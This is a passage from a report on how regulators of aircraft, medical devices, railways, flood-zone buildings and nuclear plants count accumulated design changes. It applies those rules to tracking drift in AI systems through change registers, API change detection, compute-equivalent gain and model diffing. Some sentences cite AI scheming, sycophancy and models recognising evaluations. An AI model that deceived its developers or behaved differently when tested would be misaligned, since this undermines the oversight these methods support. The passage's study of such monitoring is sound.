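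Renaming an aircraft doesn't reset the count of earlier changes. The FAA treats the model name as a business decision and notes that some very different products share a name, while some nearly identical ones have different names. Whether a change is significant depends on its size. Under a similar rule, the chatbot developer who renamed the seventh version would have to continue the old count.

### What the count leaves out

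Minor changes automatically qualify as not significant, and the FAA's procedure applies only to major ones. A small weight increase might be counted later, when a major change makes an applicant look back, but a series of only minor changes never triggers a count. The safeguard is the judgement that each change has no appreciable effect, but people make it one change at a time, which is the weakness the count is supposed to correct.

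The FAA doesn't ordinarily add unrelated changes together. It evaluates each group for significance separately, so many small changes to different areas could leave every group below the limit. Its requirement to trace effects on untouched parts catches some interactions, but this is harder when several companies modify the same aircraft. The rulemaking committee explains that the certification basis of an independent supplemental certificate doesn't depend on any other such certificate, and that whoever installs several modifications together must make sure they are compatible. Two modifications could therefore interact badly, as the chatbot's memory and email features did, although in aviation someone is responsible for checking the combination. If one modification cannot exist without another, the applicant must submit both for evaluation as a single change.

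The applicant also chooses the baseline product, and an example from the FAA shows how that choice can reverse an earlier upgrade to newer requirements. A manufacturer gets approval for an airplane without a cabin interior, under requirements that don't include a newer rule on how seats must perform in a crash. A later owner installs an interior and chooses to meet the seat rule because its type of operation requires it. The next operator has no such obligation and installs a different interior. If the FAA finds that the new interior is not a significant change from the applicant's chosen baseline, and that the older requirements are adequate, the applicant can return to the requirements for the unmodified airplane, which don't include the seat rule.

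Even when a design change is significant, an applicant can keep older requirements if the latest version would not contribute materially to safety, or if compliance would be impractical because the effort is out of proportion to the benefit. The FAA concedes that clear criteria for impracticality are difficult to specify.

Some exceptions are sensible. Suppose a manufacturer adds winglets and needs a few new fasteners in the wing fuel tanks. The fasteners don't fully provide the lightning protection required by the latest rule, but they have sealed caps that go beyond the older rule. If the manufacturer shows that full compliance would add little safety, the FAA can accept the fasteners and include them in the approved design. But a series of exceptions, each reasonable on its own, can keep an old requirement in use for several generations of aircraft.

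### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known accidents that critics have blamed on a long series of amendments. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 under an amended type certificate. Two MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false sensor reading made a flight-control function, MCAS, push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

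Accumulated design changes were part of the background to the two 737 MAX crashes. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to offset their effect on handling. The FAA also let Boeing meet older requirements in some areas, including part of the rules on crew alerts. The pilots in both crashes had to interpret several warnings at once, and a more modern alerting system might have helped them.

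However, the more direct failure was in the assessment of MCAS itself. MCAS acted on a reading from only one sensor. During development, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight and increased how far it could move the horizontal stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened in 2019, found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

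Counting fifty years of increases in weight and thrust would not have exposed the reliance on one sensor. Engineers could have made the same mistake in an entirely new aircraft. If the FAA had required a new type certificate, Boeing would have had to redo more of its compliance work, and somebody might have noticed the flaw, though not necessarily.

The expansion of MCAS is nonetheless a small-scale example of a change growing beyond what its assessment covered. It happened within a single certification project, so a count of earlier aircraft models would not detect it. Under FAA guidance, changes during a project may require revisiting the certification basis, but this provision concerns the class of the whole product, which a stronger MCAS alone probably would not have changed. Boeing and the FAA needed a trigger for reassessing the function as well as the aircraft.

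Accumulated changes therefore help to explain why the MAX had MCAS and was held to some outdated requirements, but incomplete assessment better explains why MCAS was so dangerous. The panel addressed both problems, calling on authorities to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft and to set criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements.

### Reform after the 737 MAX

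Congress ordered a review in section 117 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It told the FAA to consider whether a type certificate should close to amendment after a fixed time, and whether a feature such as a new flight-control system should rule out an amendment. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) presents the results, which came from a working group of authorities from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan.

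The research organization MITRE weighed the costs and benefits of the time limit and advised against it. It suggested identifying the requirements most critical to safety and adjusting how far applicants could negotiate over each one. The working group reached similar conclusions, and also asked for better guidance on cumulative effects and for analysis of how each change interacts with the rest of the aircraft. Most of its members supported abolishing the exception for impracticality, but a few worried that their own legal systems might not be able to grant exemptions in its place.

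The proposal that has caused the most trouble concerns the test for a new type certificate. FAA guidance already recognizes that a series of changes can add up to a substantial one. But the rulemaking committee says people have historically compared each proposed change with the baseline product, and have sometimes not considered section 21.19 at all. The authorities maintain that the regulation was always meant to require comparison with the original design, or with a later one that had undergone a complete investigation of compliance.

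The authorities therefore want to define a "reference type design", the configuration the FAA approved in the initial type certification, as a fixed baseline for the most serious class of change. A manufacturer could move the reference forward only by showing that a later version of the entire aircraft met every requirement then in force, with no exceptions. In the authorities' view, the safety benefit comes when a manufacturer has shown that the whole product meets later requirements, as it would for a new certificate.

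### The committee's objections and counterproposal

The FAA set up the rulemaking committee in April 2024 and asked it to work out the details. In its 2024 report, the committee said it was "generally not in favor" of a reference that differs from the baseline product, but it drafted recommendations assuming the authorities would adopt one. Its members thought the test for a new certificate should depend mainly on how much compliance work a change requires. They also feared that the ban on exceptions would discourage manufacturers from testing a whole aircraft against current requirements, because a manufacturer that had done almost all of this work would still get no new reference if it fell short on one requirement.

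The committee also worried about existing products. Many are already near or beyond the proposed limits, so their next change might require a new certificate even if it improved safety. A new certificate can also subject the product to current rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. Manufacturers often base derivatives on different models within a product family, so a single original reference might fit some of them badly.

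These arguments come from an industry that would bear most of the cost, but its concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable. Commenters raised the same objection before the 2000 rule.

The committee's counterproposal begins with a scoring method. A transport airplane would need a new certificate if it differed from its reference in at least three of these respects:

- its main configuration or overall construction, such as a change from a high wing to a low wing or from metal to composite;
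- its airframe, with limits of 20 percent for fuselage circumference, 40 percent for fuselage length, 30 percent for wing or tail area and 5 degrees for wing sweep;
- its systems, if accumulated changes extensively alter the overall architecture or critical parts of the crew's controls and displays;
- its engines, if they work on a different principle;
- its thrust or maximum takeoff weight, with a limit of 45 percent.

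A combined test can detect broad change that a single number would miss, but it still allows large changes. An airplane could become 44 percent heavier and 39 percent longer, with 29 percent more wing area, without reaching any of the numerical limits. For small airplanes with nine passenger seats or fewer, the committee recommended not applying the criteria until someone had studied their impact in more detail.

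The committee supports its approach with past examples. Airbus increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle family by about 30 percent. Cessna increased the weight or thrust of its 560XL by up to 87 percent, and its fuselage length and wingspan by around 20 percent. Piper increased the thrust of the J-3 Cub by 188 percent under one type certificate. None of these changes was classified as substantial. Based on the growth figures alone, the Airbus family would meet none of the five new criteria and the Cessna would meet only one.

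The committee concludes from this history that thrust and weight are poor measures of how much new investigation a design needs. It may be right, since a more powerful engine can leave much of an aircraft unchanged. But the past classifications are themselves in dispute. If officials were comparing each version with the one before, they would have found few substantial changes, however much the designs had changed in total. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how much of the original compliance evidence still applied to the final aircraft, which the percentages don't show.

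The committee also wanted to make it easier for manufacturers to add new references to a certificate. They could use some older requirements if they showed that the design met the safety objectives of the latest ones. The committee proposed a five-year transition and exemptions for safety fixes, environmental compliance and special uses such as firefighting. Products already over the limit could grow by up to another 10 percent in characteristics such as weight, thrust and wing area. Their makers could also apply to have an over-limit version designated as a new reference, although the committee accepted that this would need further justification. If the FAA required less than a complete investigation, the count of changes would restart for that version without it passing the test that a reset is supposed to require.

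### The 2026 compromise

The committee resumed work in February 2025 and finished in July 2026 with its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The authorities still insisted that a reference design meet the requirements of an agreed date across the whole product, without exceptions. The committee still didn't generally favor this requirement, but it offered what it called a compromise.

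Much of the remaining dispute concerned timing. An application to change a transport aircraft lasts five years, and applications for other products last three. The committee says many large changes take manufacturers longer than that. If a manufacturer has to extend an application, the application's effective date can move, and newer requirements may then apply. A design that qualified as a reference when the work began might no longer qualify at the end.

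The committee therefore wanted to separate the date of the requirements for a reference design from the application date used under section 21.101. The authorities could still require the whole aircraft to meet one agreed set of requirements, and manufacturers would know that set in advance. One certificate could have several designated references. This addresses a practical problem while keeping the fixed baseline, though its value depends heavily on how old the agreed requirements may be.

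Some of the committee's other definitions would make the test for a new certificate harder to meet. Under the FAA's 2016 guidance, a substantially complete investigation is necessary when "most of the existing substantiation" no longer applies to the changed product. Under the committee's definition, the manufacturer would have to re-establish nearly all of the existing compliance data and be able to reuse little or none of it. The authorities also took "substantially complete" to mean almost complete, but they counted findings that needed re-evaluation even if the manufacturer could reuse them, and the committee's wording would exclude those findings.

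The committee also changed its proposal for when to make the comparison. In 2024 it proposed comparing the result of every major change with the reference design, but in 2026 it proposed doing so only for changes already classed as significant. A modest change that took an aircraft past the limit would therefore not trigger a comparison until a significant change followed. The test for significance does include relevant earlier changes, but that count resets whenever the manufacturer upgrades the requirements for the area concerned. An aircraft could therefore become very different from its reference design while the count for each area stayed low.

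In August 2025, the authorities had raised a related concern that the committee's earlier definition of a product-level change would likely alter how many changes count as significant, probably reducing the number. The committee simplified the definition in response.

None of this had become law by July 2026. The committee was still writing about what should happen "if the FAA proceeds", and section 21.19 still had its old wording, which doesn't mention a reference type design.

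## Recording and measuring changes to an AI system

An aircraft manufacturer can add up weight increases because weight is a single number that everyone measures the same way. An AI system has no equivalent measure, and several teams may alter different parts of it in the same week. To count accumulated change, a developer first needs a complete record of what changed, and then a way to measure how much difference it made.

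### What a change register holds

A change register lists every change since the last full assessment, including those the developer judged minor. The FAA's procedure leaves out minor changes, and a register that did the same would not help track a series of 3 percent updates.

The register should cover the same system as the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its developer. The review holds that a safety case has to describe the model, its scaffolding, its tools and the environment in which it runs. In practice, a register needs at least these parts:

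| Part of the system | What to record | A change that can look minor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version, with the data and method of any further training | Fine-tuning on harmless code examples |
| System prompt | Full text of every version | One line asking for shorter answers |
| Tools and permissions | What each tool can reach, and which actions need a person's confirmation | Letting an assistant send email without asking |
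| Agent software | Version of the scaffolding, including how it plans and combines answers | A step that merges three answers into one |
| Safety filters | Version, threshold and which traffic passes through them | A higher threshold to reduce false alarms |
| Reasoning effort | Default setting and who can change it | Lowering the default from high to medium |
| Memory | Rules for saving and retrieving, with dated snapshots of the contents | Retrieving more past tasks at a time |
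| Users and uses | Who has access, for what purpose and under whose supervision | Opening a staff tool to the public |
| Suppliers and infrastructure | Provider, model version, hardware and routing | A routine change to load balancing |

Most of these examples caused problems in the incidents and experiments described earlier. Changes to users and uses are the easiest to overlook because the software can stay the same. If a person who used to check every answer now checks one in twenty, the system has become riskier without any update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes new tasks and new policies on authority among the changes that need analysis. *Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes to high-risk AI systems under European law and covers revised oversight roles and new stop procedures.

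A product name is not enough to identify a version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that GPT-4o kept the same label throughout the sycophantic update and its reversal, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Exact version numbers or cryptographic hashes solve this problem. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Each entry in the change record should also give the date, the measured effect, the person who approved the change and the reason it was judged minor. A later reviewer can then see, for example, that twelve changes in a row were judged minor.

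A register that relies only on approvals will miss changes that nobody approved. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached people using the chatbot Grok on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A developer can catch such changes by automatically comparing the running configuration with the register and treating any mismatch as an unrecorded change. Agents that write their own memories also need snapshots, because those memories can change without approval.

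### Changes that suppliers don't announce

Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. Their software uses the model through an API (a programming interface), and the supplier can change anything behind it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that the owner of such a product can't assume that the configuration it assessed will stay the same. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends that researchers record the exact model version, provider, access route and region, because "ChatGPT" alone doesn't identify what they tested. The same details belong in a register, but they help only if the supplier keeps serving the recorded version.

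Outsiders can check whether a model has changed by comparing its answers to a fixed set of prompts with a reference set. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints, each one of four Llama models served by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers significantly different from those produced by the weights that Meta, Llama's developer, had published. One possible cause is quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent in simulations with ten answers per prompt. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

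A supplier might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which makes the change harder to notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for this kind of substitution, including cases where the supplier tries to evade detection.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked some of the providers about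 earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The count of 37 is uncertain because the researchers had no list of true changes to check it against. They used a strict threshold, so they may have missed smaller changes. The method also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach did.

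Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, and set the randomness of its answers to the minimum. A tiny change in the model can then break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce either token now always produces the same one. They found such prompts for about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate 23-day run on 53 endpoints, they saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, which customers who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

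These tests show that something changed and roughly when, but not what changed or whether it matters for safety. The customer should record the change in the register as unexplained and made by the supplier, then rerun its own safety tests. The two cheaper methods check only the start of an answer, so they could miss a new filter that edits finished answers.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Developers can measure very different changes on a single scale by converting each one into training computation. The resulting measure, effective compute, adjusts the computation used in training for better algorithms and training methods. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a model trained with it counts as having used twice the computation. Some company policies have set limits in this unit.

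Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the same idea to changes made after the original training, such as new tools, prompts and scaffolding. Their compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = *C*′ / *C*

where *C* is the computation used to train the model and *C*′ is the computation needed to train an unenhanced model that performs as well as the enhanced one. In one of their examples, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising. The pair outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26.

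Training the second model took about 0.05 percent of the original computation, so it would not have triggered an expiry condition based only on extra training, such as the 10 percent threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. This is a good reason for their separate condition on gains from prompting and scaffolding.

Suppose a developer must reassess a system when its effective compute exceeds four times that of the assessed version. The developer makes six enhancements, each equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.3. None comes near the limit alone, but the gains multiply because each one is a ratio. Effective compute is about 3.7 times the assessed level after five enhancements and 1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8 times after the sixth, so the developer must reassess. A developer who summed six increases of 30 percent would get only 2.8 times and wrongly conclude that the limit was still far away.

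The multiplication is correct only if the developer measured each gain with the earlier enhancements already in place. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task have diminishing returns, though they had too little data to test this. Diminishing returns would make the combined gain much lower than the product of gains measured separately. If the gains fall from 1.3 for the first enhancement to 1.25 for the second, 1.2 for the third and so on down to 1.05 for the sixth, the total is about 2.6 and the trigger doesn't fire. Enhancements could also reinforce each other. For example, a planning agent and a web browser may be worth far more together than separately. The product is therefore an easily calculated warning, and the developer still has to measure the system with all six enhancements installed.

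The choice of benchmark can matter more than the number of enhancements. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Google's PaLM model on scientific papers improved its performance as much as using about 5 times the compute on a test of school mathematics, but about 1,700 times on a harder test. A fourfold limit therefore has no clear meaning until the developer names a benchmark. Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates implausibly high. They relied on other people's published results, often for models that differed in more than size, and recommend controlled experiments within one family of models.

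On some tasks the ratio doesn't exist. A bare model may be unable to match an agent that can search the web and run code, however much extra training it gets, and then there is no *C*′ to calculate. Compute-equivalent gain also measures capability, not safety, so removing a filter or making a chatbot more sycophantic could leave the gain at exactly 1.

### Scores on capability tests

A developer can more simply run the same tests on the assessed version and the current one and compare the scores. The scores are easy to interpret, for instance as the share of hacking exercises a model completes, and the developer doesn't need a family of models for comparison.

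According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update reopens only those steps in the reasoning whose subject, conditions or assumptions it changes, so the developer doesn't have to rebuild the whole evaluation each time. Task definitions and scoring rules can often carry over, but claims about the model's answers need new evidence if the tested version has changed materially. The paper also recommends reporting the actual estimate and its uncertainty even when a policy uses a cut-off. A register that contains only the word "pass" can't show accumulated change, such as a score rising gradually from 20 towards a limit of 40.

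The same paper suggests rotating the test questions that developers hold back. New questions make it harder for a model to score well because it has seen the test, but they also make new scores incomparable with old ones. The developer can restore the comparison by giving the new questions to the assessed version as well. This requires a working copy of that version, including its original weights, prompt, tools and filters. If the developer discards any of these, it can no longer properly measure changes against a fixed baseline.

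Test scores miss whatever the tests don't cover, as OpenAI discovered with sycophancy. They can also stay the same while behaviour changes. For pairs of Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (*R*² = 0.392) between accuracy on a programming test and a measure of how different the answers were. In one pair, both endpoints got fewer than 10 percent of the problems right, but one wrote faulty code while the other produced nonsense with long strings of exclamation marks.

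### Comparing two versions directly

Programmers use a tool called "diff" to see which lines of a file have changed. Researchers have borrowed the name for model diffing, which can compare either the outputs of two versions of a model or what happens inside them.

The test by Gao and colleagues can detect a change in behaviour and measure its size. For each prompt, the researcher collects several answers from each version and calculates the average similarity of two answers from the old version (*a*), of two from the new version (*b*) and of one from each (*c*). The estimated distance is *a* + *b* − 2*c*. It is zero if the versions answer alike, and it grows as answers from different versions become less similar than answers from the same one. The usual similarity score counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. On this scale, one company's version of Llama-3 8B was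 0.03 away from Meta's published weights, about as far as those weights were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The distance between a system's answers before and after a change is a very poor measure of danger. A friendlier tone could alter almost every answer, while a new willingness to help with one kind of weapon would barely affect the average distance, and would not affect it at all unless the prompts asked about that weapon.

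Comparing the internals of two models can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder, a small network that learns a common dictionary of features for two models. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. A feature that only one model uses may point to a real difference in behaviour. Researchers had previously used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, and the paper extends them to models with different architectures. This is useful when comparing against a fixed baseline, because the last fully assessed version may belong to an older generation.

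Ordinary crosscoders tend to find what two models have in common, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B without specifying political topics in advance, and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers in the expected way.

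Some researchers have suggested that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but only as a hypothetical case. Better evidence of practical use comes from Anthropic, which used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

In a test on artificial data with known answers, the reserved dictionary found more of the true differences but usually raised more false alarms. That is a reasonable trade-off for a safety audit if someone has time to check the alarms. The method produces a list of possible differences, not a total that a developer can compare with a limit. It also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial API rarely have. Comparing weights will not detect a new tool permission given to the same model.

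### Counting the affected claims

A developer can also measure change by how much of the safety case it puts in doubt. This requires a dynamic safety case, which engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli. Cârlan and colleagues applied it to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

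*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, describes an Evidence Validity Register that links each piece of evidence behind a claim to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and other components in use at the time of the test. The register also records the date, the tested conditions, the uncertainty and the person responsible. When something changes, the developer records which component changed, what kind of component it is and how large the change was. Depending on these details, noting the change may be enough, or someone may have to confirm that the evidence still holds or run a new test.

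Suppose a safety case has 20 claims. A new system prompt affects the evidence for three of them. A new tool affects five, including two of those three, which brings the total to six. A memory feature then affects five, one of which was already counted, which brings the total to ten. No single change affected more than a quarter of the claims, but half of them now depend on outdated evidence from an earlier version of the system.

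A claim should stay in the count until the developer has new evidence from the current system. If a quick confirmation were enough to remove it, repeated confirmations could keep the total close to zero, as a moving baseline would, even as the system became less and less like the one originally tested.

The count depends on people declaring the right links. In the earlier example of memory and email, the team responsible for a privacy claim might never have listed email permissions as relevant to it. A simple count also treats trivial and vital claims alike. It works better for changes to the parts around the model than for changes to the weights, which can affect almost every claim about behaviour. The first round of fine-tuning may push the count near its maximum, after which small and large changes look the same.

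A dynamic safety case can easily adopt a moving baseline. For example, the template that Lee and colleagues propose for systems that keep changing asks the developer to show that an update caused no statistically significant degradation compared with the "prior version or alternative system". The template gives some protection against gradual decline by also requiring safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use to check whether the claims still hold, to stay within preset limits. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version would stop the baseline from moving with every update.

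Newer methods use such measurements to adjust a claim by degrees. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) update the estimated risk of an autonomously taxiing aircraft as measurements come in. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) raises or lowers confidence in a claim with each new piece of evidence, whereas an earlier approach treated any violation of an indicator as refuting the claim. A developer could track the total loss of confidence as well as the number of affected claims. But these methods rely on data from a system already in use, so they can't replace testing before release.

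### The sum of the steps and the distance travelled

There are two ways to total a series of changes, whatever the unit. The sum of the steps adds up the size of every change and ignores its direction. The end-to-end distance is the difference between the current version and the assessed one, which is what "accumulated change" means under a fixed baseline. The two totals agree in the FAA's weight example because every step was an increase. But if one update raises a score by 3 points and the next lowers it by 3, the sum is 6 and the distance is 0.

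AlphaCode is a programming system whose designers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with a billion parameters. According to figures that Davidson and colleagues compiled, the share of problems it solved went from 6.7 percent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2 percent. The changes add up to 7.9 percentage points if rises and falls both count as positive, but the net gain is only 5.5. A limit of 6 points would therefore have been exceeded by the total but not by the net gain.

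The distance is a better guide than the sum to whether old evidence still describes the present system. If a developer tries a feature and then removes it completely, there is nothing left to reassess. A trigger based on the sum would count the removal as a second change and so discourage developers from reversing bad updates. The sum also grows with random variation between tests, even if the system never changes, because increases and decreases can't cancel once the developer has dropped their signs.

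However, a score can return to its old value even though the system has changed. Suppose a round of fine-tuning makes a chatbot give harmful answers to an additional 3 percentage points of the test prompts, and a new filter then blocks that many. The distance is zero, but the sum is 6 points, which gives the reviewer a reason to open the register and find out why the changes cancelled out. The assessed chatbot refused those requests by itself, while the current one depends on the filter, so anyone who gets past the filter reaches a less safe model than the one in the safety case. It makes sense to base the trigger on the distance and also investigate whenever the sum is much larger than the distance.

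Gao and colleagues' formula gives a squared distance, so the developer has to take square roots before adding the steps. Otherwise the sum can be misleadingly small, even less than the direct change from first version to last, which is impossible with an ordinary measure of distance. For example, if three versions lie in a straight line, each one unit from the next, the squared steps add up to 2, while the squared distance from first to last is 4.

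Neither total replaces a test of the whole system when changes interact. Both would be zero for the memory and email features if no test task used the two together. Testers can use the register to help choose tasks that do. Twelve changes form only 66 pairs, so testers could write several tasks for each pair and run them all on the one system that users have.

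## Choosing the baseline, the counting period and the limit

A developer with a change register and a way to measure change still has to decide which version to compare with, how long to keep adding up changes and how much total change to allow. Regulators of railways, medical devices, buildings in flood zones and nuclear plants have made these choices differently. The numbers in their rules mean little for AI, but a developer who copies the structure of one of those rules will also copy its loopholes.

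### Which version to compare with

The previous version is the easiest baseline to compare against. It is usually still running, the developer can test it on the same day as its replacement, and if the scores differ, only one update can be responsible. This comparison is useful for finding faults, but as the chatbot example showed, it doesn't limit the total change.

US rules on medical devices use the last assessed version as the baseline. Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends comparing every changed device with the one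 in the most recently cleared 510(k), however many smaller changes came in between, and filing when their cumulative effect reaches that threshold. The FDA's earlier guidance used the same baseline. The 2017 document is advisory and leaves software changes to separate guidance.

The argument for this baseline is that the old evidence describes that version. Suppose a manufacturer tested a pump three years ago and has since changed its motor, seals and casing. To find out whether the old tests still apply, the manufacturer needs to compare today's pump with the one it tested, not last month's.

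After each clearance, however, the newly cleared device becomes the baseline. Suppose the FDA clears device B because it is substantially equivalent to A, then C because it is equivalent to B, then D because it is equivalent to C. Nobody has had to compare D with A. The FDA's baseline catches drift between clearances but can miss drift along a chain of them, because "substantially equivalent", like "not materially different", is not transitive.

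Comparing the current version with the original would expose a chain of small changes, and aviation authorities want a reference type design for a similar reason. But the original becomes a less useful baseline as it ages. Suppose the developer cuts the chatbot's harmful responses from 1,000 per 100,000 prompts to 400, the chatbot passes a full reassessment, and the rate then drifts up to 900. The chatbot looks 10 percent better than the original, even though it is more than twice as bad as the version in the current safety case.

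A developer can use more than one baseline. The change since the last fully assessed version should determine when to reassess, and a fixed ceiling in the safety case should determine whether the system passes. Each reassessment report can also state the total change since the original version, so that reviewers see how far the system has moved over a series of approvals.

### What resets the count

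European railway law has an explicit rule for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organizational changes to railways. Unless a national rule defines significance, whoever proposes a change that affects safety must judge whether it is significant. A significant change must go through a full risk management process, including an independent assessment.

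The regulation lists six criteria for that judgement. The first five are the consequences of a failure, the novelty of the change, its complexity, whether the railway could monitor it, and whether the railway could reverse it. The sixth, "additionality", requires the proposer to consider all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it did not judge significant.

"Recent" is vague, but in the preamble the Commission says the count should include all safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the last use of the full process, or since the regulation took effect if that was later. This baseline is fixed, so a change judged insignificant still counts toward the next decision.

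The equivalent rule for AI is that only a reassessment resets the count. A manager's approval, a quiet month or a supplier's assurance shouldn't reset it, because none of them produces new evidence that the system is safe.

The railway count, like the aviation count, applies to each part of the system separately. Suppose a developer fully assesses an assistant in January and reassesses only its tools in June. The June work provides no new evidence about the weights, so the count of changes to the weights has to continue from January. If any reassessment reset every count, a quick review of email permissions could reset the count of training changes even after many had accumulated.

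After a few separate resets for different components, the baseline can combine January's weights, June's tools and September's filters. That combination may never have existed as a working system, in which case it has no test results to compare with. The developer should therefore also keep the last version it assessed as a whole, and replace it only after another full reassessment. Changes that might interact, such as the assistant's memory and its permission to send email, should stay in the count until somebody has tested them together.

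The railway rule relies heavily on the proposer's honesty. It sets no numerical limit, and the independent assessor gets involved only after the proposer classes a change as significant. Changes that the proposer considers irrelevant to safety aren't counted. But the proposer must document its decisions, and railways must summarize them in their annual safety reports. AI developers could publish a similar summary. If a developer classed 140 changes as minor and none as significant, outsiders would know to ask about those classifications.

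### How long to keep adding

Under the US flood insurance program, when the cost of repairing or improving a building reaches 50 percent of its value, the owner must bring it up to current standards, according to *SD Fundamentals* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Communities may set a lower limit.

An owner could avoid the limit by doing the work in stages. *Substantial Improvement/Damage* (2013), a guide for local officials, therefore says that FEMA requires them to count all stages of a project together. It also suggests treating all of a year's applications as a single project. Some communities go further and add up all improvements and repairs over five years, ten years or the life of the building.

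Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and its owner carries out three works costing $40,000 each. Each work is 20 percent of the value, and together they come to 60 percent. Whether the total ever reaches the limit depends on how long the owner waits between works:

| Counting period | Highest total if the works are 3 years apart | Highest total if they are 7 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 20% |
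| 5 years | 40% | 20% |
| 10 years | 60% | 40% |
| Life of the building | 60% | 60% |

A rolling counting period limits the pace of change but not the total. Under the ten-year rule, an owner could spend 49 percent of the building's value every eleven years and never have to meet current standards. Dropping old changes from the count because of their age in effect resets it without a reassessment.

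There are still reasons to use short counting periods for buildings. Local offices lose old permits, houses change hands, and it may seem unfair to count a previous owner's new kitchen against the current owner. A rule with a long period also has to specify which value of the house to compare the total with. If the house is worth $300,000 by the third round of work, the $120,000 total is only 40 percent of its current value, so the percentage needs to be calculated from a fixed baseline value too.

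Long counts are also easy to neglect. *Higher Standard*, guidance from Florida's emergency management agency, reports that many communities already had a cumulative rule but weren't enforcing it.

These reasons for a short period are weaker for AI. A developer can keep a register automatically for as long as it likes, and an old change, such as a round of fine-tuning from two years ago, can still affect how the model behaves. The counting period should therefore run from the last full assessment, with no expiry date for individual changes.

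### How much change to allow

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases one of its limits on the remaining safety margin. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a nuclear plant can make some changes without prior approval, provided that any increase in the consequences of an accident is no more than minimal. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) defines a minimal increase in radiation dose, roughly, as one that uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the operator's current calculated dose for that accident and the regulatory limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry group, adopted the same test in its draft guidance, NEI 96-07 (NEI 2000), which specifies that the current dose comes from the most up-to-date analysis.

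In one of the NRC's examples, an accident would give a person at the edge of the site a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300. The gap is 275 rem, so the operator may add 27.5. The new dose then becomes the starting point for the next change. If each change is as large as the test allows, the series runs like this:

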